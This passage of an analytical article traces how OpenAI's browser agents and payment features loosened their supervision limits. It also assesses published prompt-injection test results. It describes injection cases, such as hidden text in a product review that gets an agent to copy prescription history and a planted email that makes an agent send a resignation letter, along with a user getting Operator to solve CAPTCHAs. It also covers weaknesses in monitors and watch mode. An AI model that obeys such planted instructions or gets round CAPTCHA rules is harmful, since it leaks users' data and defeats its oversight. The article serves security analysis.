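The form probably protects the password better than takeover did, but the account gets less supervision. The August change greatly relaxed the July rule, though it mostly gave users back what they had with ChatGPT agent, apparently without watch mode.

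The Cloud browser still lets the user take over when ChatGPT gets stuck or the user asks for control. It isn't clear whether a password typed during a takeover has the same protection as one entered through the secure form. OpenAI's assurance on the help page covers credentials entered through the form, and the page doesn't mention whether screenshots stop during a takeover. In its August release notes, OpenAI promised more broadly that ChatGPT "cannot see your username or password".

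Early on, the login form often failed to appear or work. The day after the release, a MacStories reviewer could not get it to work in Safari on a Mac. Some sites' security measures blocked the login, and at other times the takeover screen froze or the login panel never appeared. On an iPhone, the form worked on a site with a simple username and password, and ChatGPT then found the information the reviewer wanted. The reviewer liked the idea but found the login screen "still too frustrating".

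OpenAI said the August change was for convenience, since people could now step away from a task that needed a login. It did not mention that the browser had refused all logins until then, or explain why they had become acceptable.

### CAPTCHAs

OpenAI trained Operator to leave CAPTCHAs to the user. Within days of the launch, however, BGR's *Watch ChatGPT's Operator AI Agent Solve A CAPTCHA Like A Human* (2025) described a user's video in which Operator asked for help with an image puzzle. The user declined and found a way around the rule, and Operator then solved several of the puzzles.

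One video doesn't show how often this worked, but it suggests that the first Operator could already solve some CAPTCHAs and that its training normally stopped it from doing so.

In July 2026, a CAPTCHA could end a Cloud browser task, but since August the user has been able to take over. A MacStories writer had to do this to get into Apple's site for affiliate partners, and passed after several puzzles. OpenAI's current help page doesn't mention CAPTCHAs, though it says that ChatGPT will ask the user to take over when it gets stuck. The launch rule therefore still seems to apply in practice in ChatGPT, even though OpenAI's advice to outside developers allows their agents to solve a CAPTCHA once the user confirms.

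Websites can also choose to allow the agent. OpenAI publishes instructions for allowing the Cloud browser, and it had a similar guide for ChatGPT agent.

### Sessions that outlast the task

In August, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reported that the Cloud browser stays logged in to sites after a task ends. This was new for the Cloud browser, but OpenAI's earlier agents had done the same. Operator launched with a button that logged it out of all sites, which would have had little use if it had been logged out after each task anyway. ChatGPT agent also kept its cookies, "just like a regular browser".

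OpenAI gives no fixed time limit for a session. It lasts until the user clears it or it expires, and the website usually sets the expiry time. A bank may end a session after a few idle minutes, while a shop may keep someone signed in for months. The session is in the remote browser, so it isn't tied to one device. After signing in on an iPhone, the MacStories reviewer could have ChatGPT use the same accounts from a Mac.

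Notebookcheck pointed out that a session cookie can be enough to enter an account without the password or the second security code. Someone who stole the cookie might therefore get in, but Notebookcheck did not report that this had happened with the Cloud browser.

A more ordinary risk is that the agent has access to an account during a task that doesn't need it. Suppose a user signs in to a pharmacy's website in September so that ChatGPT can check a prescription. In October they ask it to compare sunscreen prices, and it returns to the same site. If the session is still active, ChatGPT doesn't ask them to log in again, and it probably doesn't ask permission to open the site, because they have already allowed it. The agent can then read the prescription history, and someone could hide instructions in a sunscreen review telling the agent to copy that history somewhere else.

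Asking the user to log in at the start of each task would remind them what they were giving the agent access to. It would also annoy someone who checks the same account every morning, and would defeat the purpose of scheduling a task to run while they are asleep.

Users can end a session by clearing the Cloud browser's cookies in ChatGPT's settings, either for one site or for all of them. Signing out of a site on their own laptop wouldn't normally end the agent's session, because the laptop has a separate one. Notebookcheck wrote that users could not sign the agent out from the website, but many services have an option to sign out on every device, which should normally end the agent's session too.

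### Saved logins for dots

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI removed the need to type a password for some logins. According to OpenAI release notes quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a dot could sign in to "supported websites" with the user's approval. The saved login can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, 1Password, or the password manager on an iPhone or Android phone.

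With 1Password, the user picks the saved login, checks the website's address and approves. OpenAI says this doesn't show the password to the model. Xcelcor does not report the same assurance for the other two sources, and it found no help page for ChatGPT's password manager. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT doesn't store credentials was about the sign-in form. A password manager has to store credentials somewhere, so people who use OpenAI's may be trusting the company with more than they did in August.

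1Password also lists ChatGPT Work among the agents it connects to and describes a similar process, in which the agent asks for a login and the user approves or denies the request. 1Password saves the details of any new account in the user's vault, so it seems to expect agents to help people open accounts too.

Approving a saved login takes less effort than typing a password, and it may be safer in some ways. Users have no reason to paste the password into the chat, where OpenAI's protections don't apply, and they can more easily use a long, unique password. But people may approve a login as quickly as they dismiss other pop-ups, and one approval lets the dot use the account until the session expires.

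The request may also come at an unexpected time, because dots can start work on their own. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published the same day, describes a dot that notices a television the user recently bought is on sale for $300 less. The dot checks whether the shop will match the price and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. If it needed the user's account at the shop, it might ask to sign in for a task the user had never requested. With Operator, the user always started the task that led to a login.

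OpenAI still requires the user to take over for some steps after the login. According to Xcelcor, these are the most sensitive actions, "like changing a password or transferring money". The user would therefore have to make a bank transfer themselves in the dot's browser. This is somewhat looser than the launch rule if the dot can help with the steps before the transfer, since Operator was supposed to decline banking transactions altogether. It is stricter than requiring a confirmation, after which the agent would send the money itself. OpenAI's late-November help page for ChatGPT Work has no such takeover rule for transfers and requires only a confirmation before financial commitments.

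## Entering payment details and buying

Paying on a website involves supplying the card details, authorising the purchase, and pressing the button that places the order. When an agent does the shopping, the user can do some of these steps and leave the rest to the agent.

An agent that never sees the card number can still order the wrong thing with a card the shop has saved. If it has seen the number, it could leak it even when the user approves every order.

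The table shows who performed each action in each product, including Instant Checkout, a buy button that OpenAI added to ordinary ChatGPT conversations in 2025.

| Product | Card details | Authorisation | Final button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | User, during a takeover | User | Operator |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | User, on the shop's site | User | ChatGPT agent |
| Instant Checkout, September 2025 | User, with a card on file or another card | User | User |
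| Cloud browser, July 2026 | User, outside the Cloud browser | User | User |
| Cloud browser, November 2026 | Not explained | User | ChatGPT, or the user if ChatGPT can't finish |
| ChatGPT Wallet, November 2026 | User saves a card once, and the payment network issues a substitute for each purchase | User, with a security check | The user's dot |

The user authorised the purchase in every case. The changes were in who handled the card and who pressed the button.

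### Card numbers in Operator

Operator normally pressed the order button itself after the user had typed in the card details and approved the order. Many shops put the card form and the order button on the same page, so the user could also press the button before handing control back to Operator, in which case Operator didn't need to ask for approval.

Takeover may have protected card numbers less well than passwords. Operator resumed taking screenshots after a takeover, and browsers usually hide passwords behind dots but often leave card numbers legible. If the user typed a card number and returned control on the same page, Operator's next screenshot might have included it. OpenAI may have masked card number fields, though it didn't mention this in its launch post. Users could have reduced the risk by moving on to the order summary before returning control, since shops normally show only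 the last four digits there.

Users did not have to enter payment details if the shop already had their card on file. OpenAI suggested saving prompts for repeated tasks, such as restocking groceries on Instacart. If the user was logged in and had a saved card, a repeat order might have needed only their approval. Users therefore had to take over to enter payment details mainly at new shops, but they had to confirm purchases at every shop.

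### Everyday purchases by ChatGPT agent

OpenAI publicly described ChatGPT agent much as it had described Operator. The instructions in Rutledge's copy allowed the agent to complete everyday purchases, "including those that involve the user's credentials or payment information". Read alone, this seems more permissive than it was, because a later line barred the agent from asking for payment information. It had to open the site and "ask the user to enter their information directly" instead.

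The two instructions are compatible if the agent could buy with a card that the user had entered or the shop had saved. The user and the agent would then have divided the three acts the same way they did with Operator.

The agent was not supposed to ask for a card number, but a user could still give it one. The same instructions allowed the agent to transcribe the text in a picture of a credit card. Someone who uploaded a photo of their card and wrote "use this one" would have shown the model the number that a takeover was meant to hide. The instructions don't make clear whether the agent should then have typed the number into a shop's form.

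They also don't define "everyday" or set a price limit. The next sentence rules out bank transfers and share trading, so the word probably meant ordinary shopping rather than cheap items. If so, a $2,000 laptop could have qualified, though the agent still had to ask before buying it.

The permission for everyday purchases was probably not a relaxation, because Operator could already place orders. OpenAI had launched it in collaboration with companies such as DoorDash, StubHub and Instacart.

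### Instant Checkout

OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025 (*Buy it in ChatGPT*, 2025). It let US users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans buy one item at a time from US Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation. OpenAI planned to add multi-item carts and more than a million Shopify merchants.

The buyer tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. Subscribers could pay with their card on file with ChatGPT. ChatGPT then sent the order to the seller's system, and the seller either declined it or accepted it and took the payment.

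After this change, subscribers still authorised the purchase, but they no longer had to type a card number at each new shop, and they pressed the final button themselves instead of leaving it to an agent. ChatGPT also no longer had to click through a checkout page, where it might have pressed the wrong thing or read hidden instructions.

Instant Checkout paid with a token, a code that stands in for the card. OpenAI said each token required the user's permission and worked only for a specific amount and merchant. A thief couldn't use a stolen token to spend more than that amount or to buy from another merchant.

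According to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), OpenAI quickly moved away from Instant Checkout, and by March 2026 it had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products. In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) described Instant Checkout as an earlier experiment that had struggled. It is unclear when, or whether, OpenAI removed the last of the buy buttons.

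### Payments in the Cloud browser

In July 2026, OpenAI barred the Cloud browser from signing in and making payments. ChatGPT could find a lamp in stock at a nearby shop and return the page, but the user again had to sign in, enter payment details and place the order on their own device. A year earlier, ChatGPT agent had been able to place the order.

OpenAI had lifted this restriction by November, and ChatGPT could make a payment once the user confirmed it in the chat. The change may have come with sign-in on 25 August, since many shop accounts store the customer's card, but OpenAI's August description of sign-in is inconclusive.

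OpenAI doesn't explain how card details reach the shop. It tells users never to paste them into the conversation, and it describes a secure form for usernames and passwords but none for cards. ChatGPT could presumably use a card saved in the user's account at the shop, or the user could take over and type the number. However, OpenAI doesn't promise on its help page that screenshots stop during a takeover.

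Users may also find it hard to predict whether they or ChatGPT will complete a purchase. OpenAI warns that a site may not support a transaction step and that the user may have to finish the purchase. Someone who asks ChatGPT to buy concert tickets and then steps away might therefore return to find the tickets in the cart but not paid for.

### How ChatGPT Wallet works

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI gave dots, the personal agents that can keep working between conversations, a way to pay, called ChatGPT Wallet. The user saves a card once. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino-language edition of its release notes, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describe what happens at checkout:

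1. The user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the selected card.
2. The user authorises the purchase with a biometric check, such as Face ID or Touch ID. This creates a record of what they allowed the dot to buy.
3. The payment network issues a substitute credential with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
4. The dot completes the purchase with the substitute, and the charge goes to the user's real card.

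Neither the dot nor the shop receives the real card details.

The order of these steps makes the approval harder to skip. Operator relied on its model to detect that it was about to make a purchase and pause for approval. With Wallet, the payment network issues the substitute only after the user has passed the check, so a dot that failed to request approval would have nothing to pay with. A fingerprint or face scan also makes it harder for someone else to approve a purchase on a device the user has left unlocked.

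Wallet's tokens work with shops' existing checkouts, according to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026). This is a practical advantage over Instant Checkout, which required each seller to connect its systems to ChatGPT.

The shop still has to allow the agent to buy. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that United Airlines had said it would block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site. Fraud systems may also decline a genuine order because software placed it. OpenAI has asked websites to recognise signed requests from its agents, which would help them distinguish a customer's agent from an unwanted bot. In the meantime, it tells users to look for the merchant's confirmation, because approving a purchase doesn't guarantee that the order went through.

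At launch, OpenAI limited Wallet to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who were at least 18 and had an eligible US-issued card and a US billing address. On 2 December, it extended Wallet to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The approval rule stayed the same. OpenAI told users in its announcement that day, "You review and approve every purchase" (reproduced in Releasebot, 2026, *OpenAI Release Notes*).

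OpenAI may also plan to offer Wallet outside dots. The short description attached to OpenAI's launch announcement mentions ChatGPT Work and Codex as well.

### Buying a sweater with Operator and with Wallet

OpenAI used a new sweater as an example of something to buy with Wallet. Suppose a user wants a navy wool sweater in medium for less than $80. A shop they have never used has one for $72, including delivery, and doesn't require an account.

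In January 2025, Operator would have found the sweater, chosen the size and gone to the checkout. At the card form, it would have asked the user to take over and type the card number, expiry date and security code. Once the user had returned control, Operator would have asked for approval before placing the $72 order.

With Wallet, a dot does the same shopping. At checkout, the user sees the shop's name, the sweater, the $72 total and the card they selected, and approves the purchase with Face ID. The dot then pays with the substitute credential and places the order.

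The user no longer has to type card details into the shop's page, so checkout interrupts them once instead of twice. They still have to approve each purchase, and OpenAI still keeps their real card number from the model. Wallet also keeps the number from the shop, whereas with Operator the shop received it and could have lost it in a data breach.

OpenAI has therefore replaced the payment takeover rather than dropped it. The user does less work, and the card number is probably safer. The difference is smaller on a second visit to the same shop, because the shop may have saved the card the first time.

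When users typed in their card details, they spent perhaps half a minute on the shop's own checkout page, where they might have noticed that a sweater was the wrong size or that the shop didn't accept returns. With Wallet, they can approve a summary in a second or two. OpenAI's release note says that the summary includes the items, but not whether it shows their size, colour or return terms.

This could matter if the sweater doesn't fit. Wallet preserves the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. A sweater that is too tight probably wouldn't qualify, so the user would depend on the shop's return policy.

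It would also help to know whether the shop or the dot provides the summary. If the shop sends the total directly to Wallet, the user can catch a dot that has misread the price. If the dot fills in the summary, it could repeat its mistake, and the user would approve $72 for an order that costs $172. A substitute credential that worked only for the approved amount would block the larger charge. Instant Checkout's tokens had that limit, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its release note whether Wallet's do. Without that limit, the record of the user's approval might still help them dispute the difference.

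OpenAI described Wallet as helping people complete purchases and giving their agents "a way to pay that businesses ...". Inquisitr quoted Chaya Nayak, who leads product for monetization and payments at OpenAI, as saying that when someone finds a product they are excited about, the company wants "to be able to get them through to that endpoint".

OpenAI may also benefit from this, though less directly than before. Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on Instant Checkout purchases, but Constantin reported that the company was taking no cut of Wallet purchases for now.

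### Purchases that don't go through Wallet

Wallet can enforce its security check only when a dot pays with Wallet. If the user has a card saved at the shop, a dot signed in to their account might be able to order the sweater with that card. The user would then get a chance to approve the order only if the dot asked, as was the case with Operator.

OpenAI's release note doesn't mention a rule that dots must use Wallet whenever it is available, though there may be one. Saved logins, which OpenAI introduced for dots on 2 December, make it easier for a dot to reach accounts with stored cards. A user who wants the security check on every order could remove their card from the shop's account.

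On the same day, OpenAI said that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. This could spare someone from approving the sweater in the chat and again in Wallet, but it also requires the dot to judge what the user has already allowed. "Get me the navy one" might be permission to order the sweater, or just to put it in the cart. If the dot guessed wrong, the user would still have to pass the security check in Wallet, but with a card saved at the shop, they might not find out until the order confirmation arrived.

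### Approving purchases in advance

OpenAI expects to loosen the authorisation step as well. In a statement that Steele quoted, the company said users would eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent by setting clear parameters". They could approve purchases in advance within spending limits, categories or time periods that they set. OpenAI said this would come with stronger safeguards, including biometric checks and clear records of authorisation.

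The user would then authorise a rule, such as spending up to $100 on clothes in December, and the dot would decide on each purchase. It could buy the $72 sweater overnight, before the last medium sold out. It could also buy two $45 sweaters in the wrong size, and the user would find out in the morning.

A spending limit caps the loss but doesn't make a mistake less likely. It would also give limited protection against prompt injection, because hidden text on a shop's page could get the dot to choose a $95 sweater over the $72 one, and the purchase would still be within the limit. Restricting the category of purchase wouldn't help either, because both are clothes.

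Advance approval may suit some purchases better than others. Axios reported in June that Codex agents might eventually buy computing services on their own within limits the user sets. A developer can specify the service and the maximum price quite precisely, and doesn't have to worry about size or fit.

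## OpenAI's reasons for the changes and the evidence on prompt injection

OpenAI often changed a limit without explaining why, but its 2025 launch posts contain a general argument for relaxing limits over time:

1. Release the agent to a few people with strict limits, so that early failures do less harm.
2. Learn from how people use it.
3. Use what you learn to improve the safeguards.
4. Once the safeguards are good enough, let in more people and ask each of them to do less supervising.

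In its Operator post, OpenAI wrote that it was "starting small" to learn from users and would expand access "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale". It did not announce plans to change how much users had to supervise until six months later, when it said it would keep adjusting oversight to make ChatGPT agent "more useful while ensuring it's safe to use".

Step 4 can hold even if the total risk rises. If better safeguards halve the chance that an attack succeeds, but people give the agent ten times as many tasks, there will be about five times as many successful attacks. OpenAI acknowledged something like this in July 2025, when it said ChatGPT agent's overall risk profile was higher than Operator's despite the stronger safeguards. The argument works only if the risk to each user is low enough to be worth the convenience.

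Outsiders can't easily check step 2, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often its agents encounter real injections or how many succeed. It has published much more about step 3, as test results.

### Test results from 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI reported that 20% of the prompt injections in its test succeeded against o3 Operator, down from 23% against the first Operator. OpenAI didn't say how many attacks it tested. If it tested 100, the drop would be three attacks, which could easily be chance. OpenAI had not changed its main defence, a separate monitor. The published evidence therefore shows little progress in Operator's first four months.

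In July, OpenAI reported separate results for different kinds of attack. The table shows how often each model resisted them in the visual browser.

| Attack | First Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of data the agent would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

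An attacker might steal data already in the conversation, such as a delivery address the user typed. To steal data from elsewhere, such as the user's email, the attacker has to get the agent to look for it.

ChatGPT agent did better than the first Operator on all three tests, but worse than o3 Operator on both kinds of theft. It failed to resist a third of the attacks that required it to fetch data, compared with a quarter for o3 Operator. OpenAI didn't explain the drop. The drop was a concern because ChatGPT agent could also read connected apps and so had more data to fetch.

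ChatGPT agent scored 99.5% on prompt injection tests in its text browser, but OpenAI had generated the examples artificially. The 95% score for irrelevant instructions came from scenarios that human testers found while attacking the agent, and these scenarios may have been harder.

All of these tests covered the model alone. In the product, the monitor might have paused the agent, or the user might have refused a confirmation or noticed the problem in watch mode. If these protections had stopped nine out of ten attacks that fooled the model, a 33% failure rate would have fallen to about 3%. But neither the May nor the July card gives a success rate for the monitors. The protections can also fail together, since a message that looks like a routine request may fool the model, the monitor and the user.

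But a real attacker can keep rewriting an attack until it works, which a fixed set of test cases doesn't capture. The figures could therefore overstate or understate the product's vulnerability.

In February 2025, a security researcher demonstrated that a prompt injection could make Operator leak data from an account the user was logged in to. Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had several cybersecurity organisations attack it, but withheld the details to avoid helping future attackers. That is a good reason not to publish the attacks themselves, but it is less clear why OpenAI couldn't publish how often they worked.

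### Atlas and its critics

When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). Stuckey said OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added systems to detect attacks, and that it could respond quickly to new ones.

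Willison liked the rapid response but doubted that the other defences would be enough. He argued that in security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He also thought it unfair to make users decide which sites and tasks were safe.

He then tried watch mode on GitHub and an online banking site, and Atlas kept working on both after he switched to another application. Stuckey had said the agent would pause if the user moved away from the tab, so the tab may have still counted as active with another program in front of it. If so, watch mode worked as designed but did not ensure that the user was watching.

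Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a new way to find weaknesses in the browser agent by training a model to attack it. The model wrote an injection, ran it in a simulation, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the injection before trying again. OpenAI said this produced attack strategies that its human testers and outside researchers had not reported.

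In one example, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI didn't say whether the agent asked for confirmation first. OpenAI used attacks like this to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users.

OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before or after the update. According to Tech Digest, a spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced successful attacks. Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security firm Wiz, said that browser agents tend to combine "moderate autonomy with very high access". Better training addresses only the agent's behaviour, but much of the danger comes from what the agent can access.

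OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder called this comparison misleading. A scammer has to fool each person separately, whereas an injection that works on one copy of a model may well work on all of them.

### Limiting the damage

By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on limiting the harm from attacks that succeed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, with instructions to send an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI wrote that filters usually miss attacks like this because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie.

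OpenAI compared an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. For ChatGPT, the company said that dangerous actions and transmissions of sensitive data "should not happen silently or without appropriate safeguards".

One such safeguard is meant to stop leaks through web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT checks an address against an index of public pages, which OpenAI compiles without access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, it probably doesn't contain the user's private data, so ChatGPT can open it automatically. Otherwise ChatGPT looks for another page or warns the user.

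OpenAI had considered allowing only well-known sites, but some of those redirect visitors elsewhere. One of its clearest arguments for interrupting users less often was its worry that frequent warnings would "train people to click through prompts without thinking".

The check has a narrow purpose and doesn't, for example, stop a page from misleading the agent into ordering the wrong item. OpenAI described the check months before releasing ChatGPT Work, so it isn't clear whether it covers the code that ChatGPT Work runs, which can reach the open internet by default.

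### Results from 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking's resistance to prompt injection on examples from the same data it had used for training. OpenAI wrote that the results therefore didn't show whether the model could resist unfamiliar attacks. A model can do well on such a test by learning to recognize those particular attacks.

The company's next attacking model, GPT-Red, found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Human testers evidently missed many of GPT-5.1's weaknesses, and they may also have missed many in earlier models that OpenAI tested mainly with people.

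OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. But browser agents mostly face indirect attacks, in which the attacker's instructions are in something the agent reads. Sol failed on 3.77% of these, and the smaller versions, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94%, according to an OpenAI update of 3 August cited in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

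These results are relevant to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), dated 6 August, says that ChatGPT Work was still using the July versions of Sol and Luna, although ordinary chats had moved to newer ones.

GPT-6 Astra, which followed on 3 September, did much better. OpenAI published results from its own test and from Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attacks.

| Test of indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
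|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks that succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan: chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Astra's failure rate fell by about 94% on OpenAI's test and by about two-thirds on Gray Swan's. OpenAI had trained Astra against attackers like the ones in its own test, so the Gray Swan result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks. It also accounts for repeated attempts, which a real attacker could make.

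Willison's point about 99% still applies to rates this low. If 10,000 users' agents each encountered one of OpenAI's test attacks, about 377 attacks would succeed against Sol and 21 against Astra without other protections. But an attacker would look for an attack that worked and send it to everyone, rather than choose attacks at random.

Before releasing dots, OpenAI tested them in conditions closer to real use. It sent simulated dots 16,600 malicious emails, mixed in with about twice as many harmless ones, and none of the malicious emails succeeded. An attacker that revised each email after seeing how the dot responded also failed in all 2,638 attempts.

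Human testers found weaknesses, and OpenAI released dots with some known vulnerabilities. It said that attacks "typically needed significant setup" and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and that they were often hard to reproduce. This is one of the few times OpenAI published a specific argument that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### The case for asking less of users

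The models have clearly become better at resisting injection. The improvement since Operator can't be quantified because OpenAI changed its tests too often, but Gray Swan ran the same attacks on Sol and Astra and found a large difference. Limits designed for a model that failed to resist about a fifth of test attacks may be excessive for Astra.

Human oversight may also be less effective than it seems. OpenAI hasn't published how often people catch a bad action when an agent asks for approval, but Anthropic has tested this with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of the commands.

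Anthropic had a product to promote, and people might pay more attention to their own bank account than to a paid coding session. Still, if most people miss a dangerous command when the software stops to ask about it, they will probably also miss a wrong click in a browser they have been watching for 20 minutes. Losing watch mode may therefore have reduced protection only slightly, especially if OpenAI put the effort into better monitors.

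OpenAI has also limited what an attacker can gain by keeping passwords and card numbers from the model and requiring a biometric check for ChatGPT Wallet payments. It advises users against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. An instruction to forward tax documents is more clearly suspicious if the user has asked only for the date of a dentist's appointment.

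OpenAI kept some checks. The Cloud browser should still ask before making payments and other commitments, so a successful injection would often need the user's approval to do serious damage.

### The case that OpenAI moved too fast

The evidence for dots doesn't apply to the Cloud browser in August 2026. OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August, apparently without watch mode, nine days before it released Astra. ChatGPT Work was probably still using GPT-5.6 at the time. In Gray Swan's test, an attacker with 15 attempts had about a one-in-four chance of getting past Sol, and OpenAI published that figure only after adding sign-in.

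OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an injection test of the whole Cloud browser, with a signed-in account, the monitors running and the user away, which might have shown that the product was safe enough. Around the same time, baeke.info (2026), summarizing Willison's post on ChatGPT Work, reported that OpenAI had not explained how the product defends against injection. OpenAI had by then published results for the models, but these didn't show how the rest of the product would stop an attack that fooled the model.

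Willison's "lethal trifecta" helps explain why some of the changes matter more than others. The term describes a system that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. He argues that the only reliable way to prevent data theft is to remove one of the three.

Two of ChatGPT agent's launch limits came close to doing this. Disabling memory removed some of the private data, and restricting the terminal mostly closed off one way to send data out. Neither depended on the model detecting an attack. OpenAI has since loosened both in newer products, so it now relies more on the model and the monitors, which can be fooled.

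Lockdown Mode restores some of these restrictions for people who turn it on. Willison pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined data thief. Stuckey answered that Lockdown Mode is "not meant for everyone", and that people at higher risk because of their work or data would find the loss of features worthwhile. This division is reasonable, but it requires people to know that they are at higher risk.

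OpenAI's products have also moved away from its advice. In October 2025, Stuckey recommended using Atlas while logged in mainly for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". A year later, OpenAI was promoting dots as always-on agents "built to handle everything", including email. The human testers found that highly permissive instructions made dots easier to attack, and a user who wants an agent to handle everything has good reason to give such instructions.

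The argument that people are bad at reviewing actions only supports replacing a human check with a better automatic one, as Anthropic did, and measuring both. OpenAI has published results for the automatic reviewer it tested with dots, but it doesn't seem to have compared watch mode with whatever replaced it in the Cloud browser.

On balance, the published evidence supports reducing supervision of agents running on Astra much better than it supports the August change to the Cloud browser. OpenAI may have had better unpublished evidence. But by its own account the models had improved a great deal by September, so waiting a few weeks would have given it a stronger case.

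### Whether OpenAI set a threshold

OpenAI does not appear to have published a threshold, such as a maximum success rate for attacks, for relaxing any of the launch limits. When it stated a condition, as it did for expanding access to Operator and for changing watch mode, it left the decision to its own judgement.

The closest thing to a published criterion for relaxing the limits is OpenAI's standard for removing a warning label. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for features such as internet access in Codex, its coding agent. It said it would remove the label from a feature once security advances had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks for general use. On a help page, OpenAI says it may do so once the risks are "reasonably mitigated". It gives no figure in either place, and removing a label doesn't change what the agent can do.

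For some other dangers, OpenAI sets out in advance what would trigger stronger safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level and added protections. Outsiders can compare this definition with the evidence, even though it isn't a number. There seems to be no equivalent definition for when an agent can read email without the user watching.

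A single number would have drawbacks. Attackers adapt, so a model could pass a test in May and fail against a new technique in June. OpenAI could also be tempted to choose easier tests. But it could publish a minimum standard without promising to relax a limit as soon as the agent met it. For watch mode, the standard might be a maximum rate of data theft in an outside test of the complete product. The test would use attacks that OpenAI had not trained on, with nobody watching the agent.

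The question will come up again if OpenAI lets users approve purchases in advance, because it hasn't said how well its promised safeguards for this would have to work.
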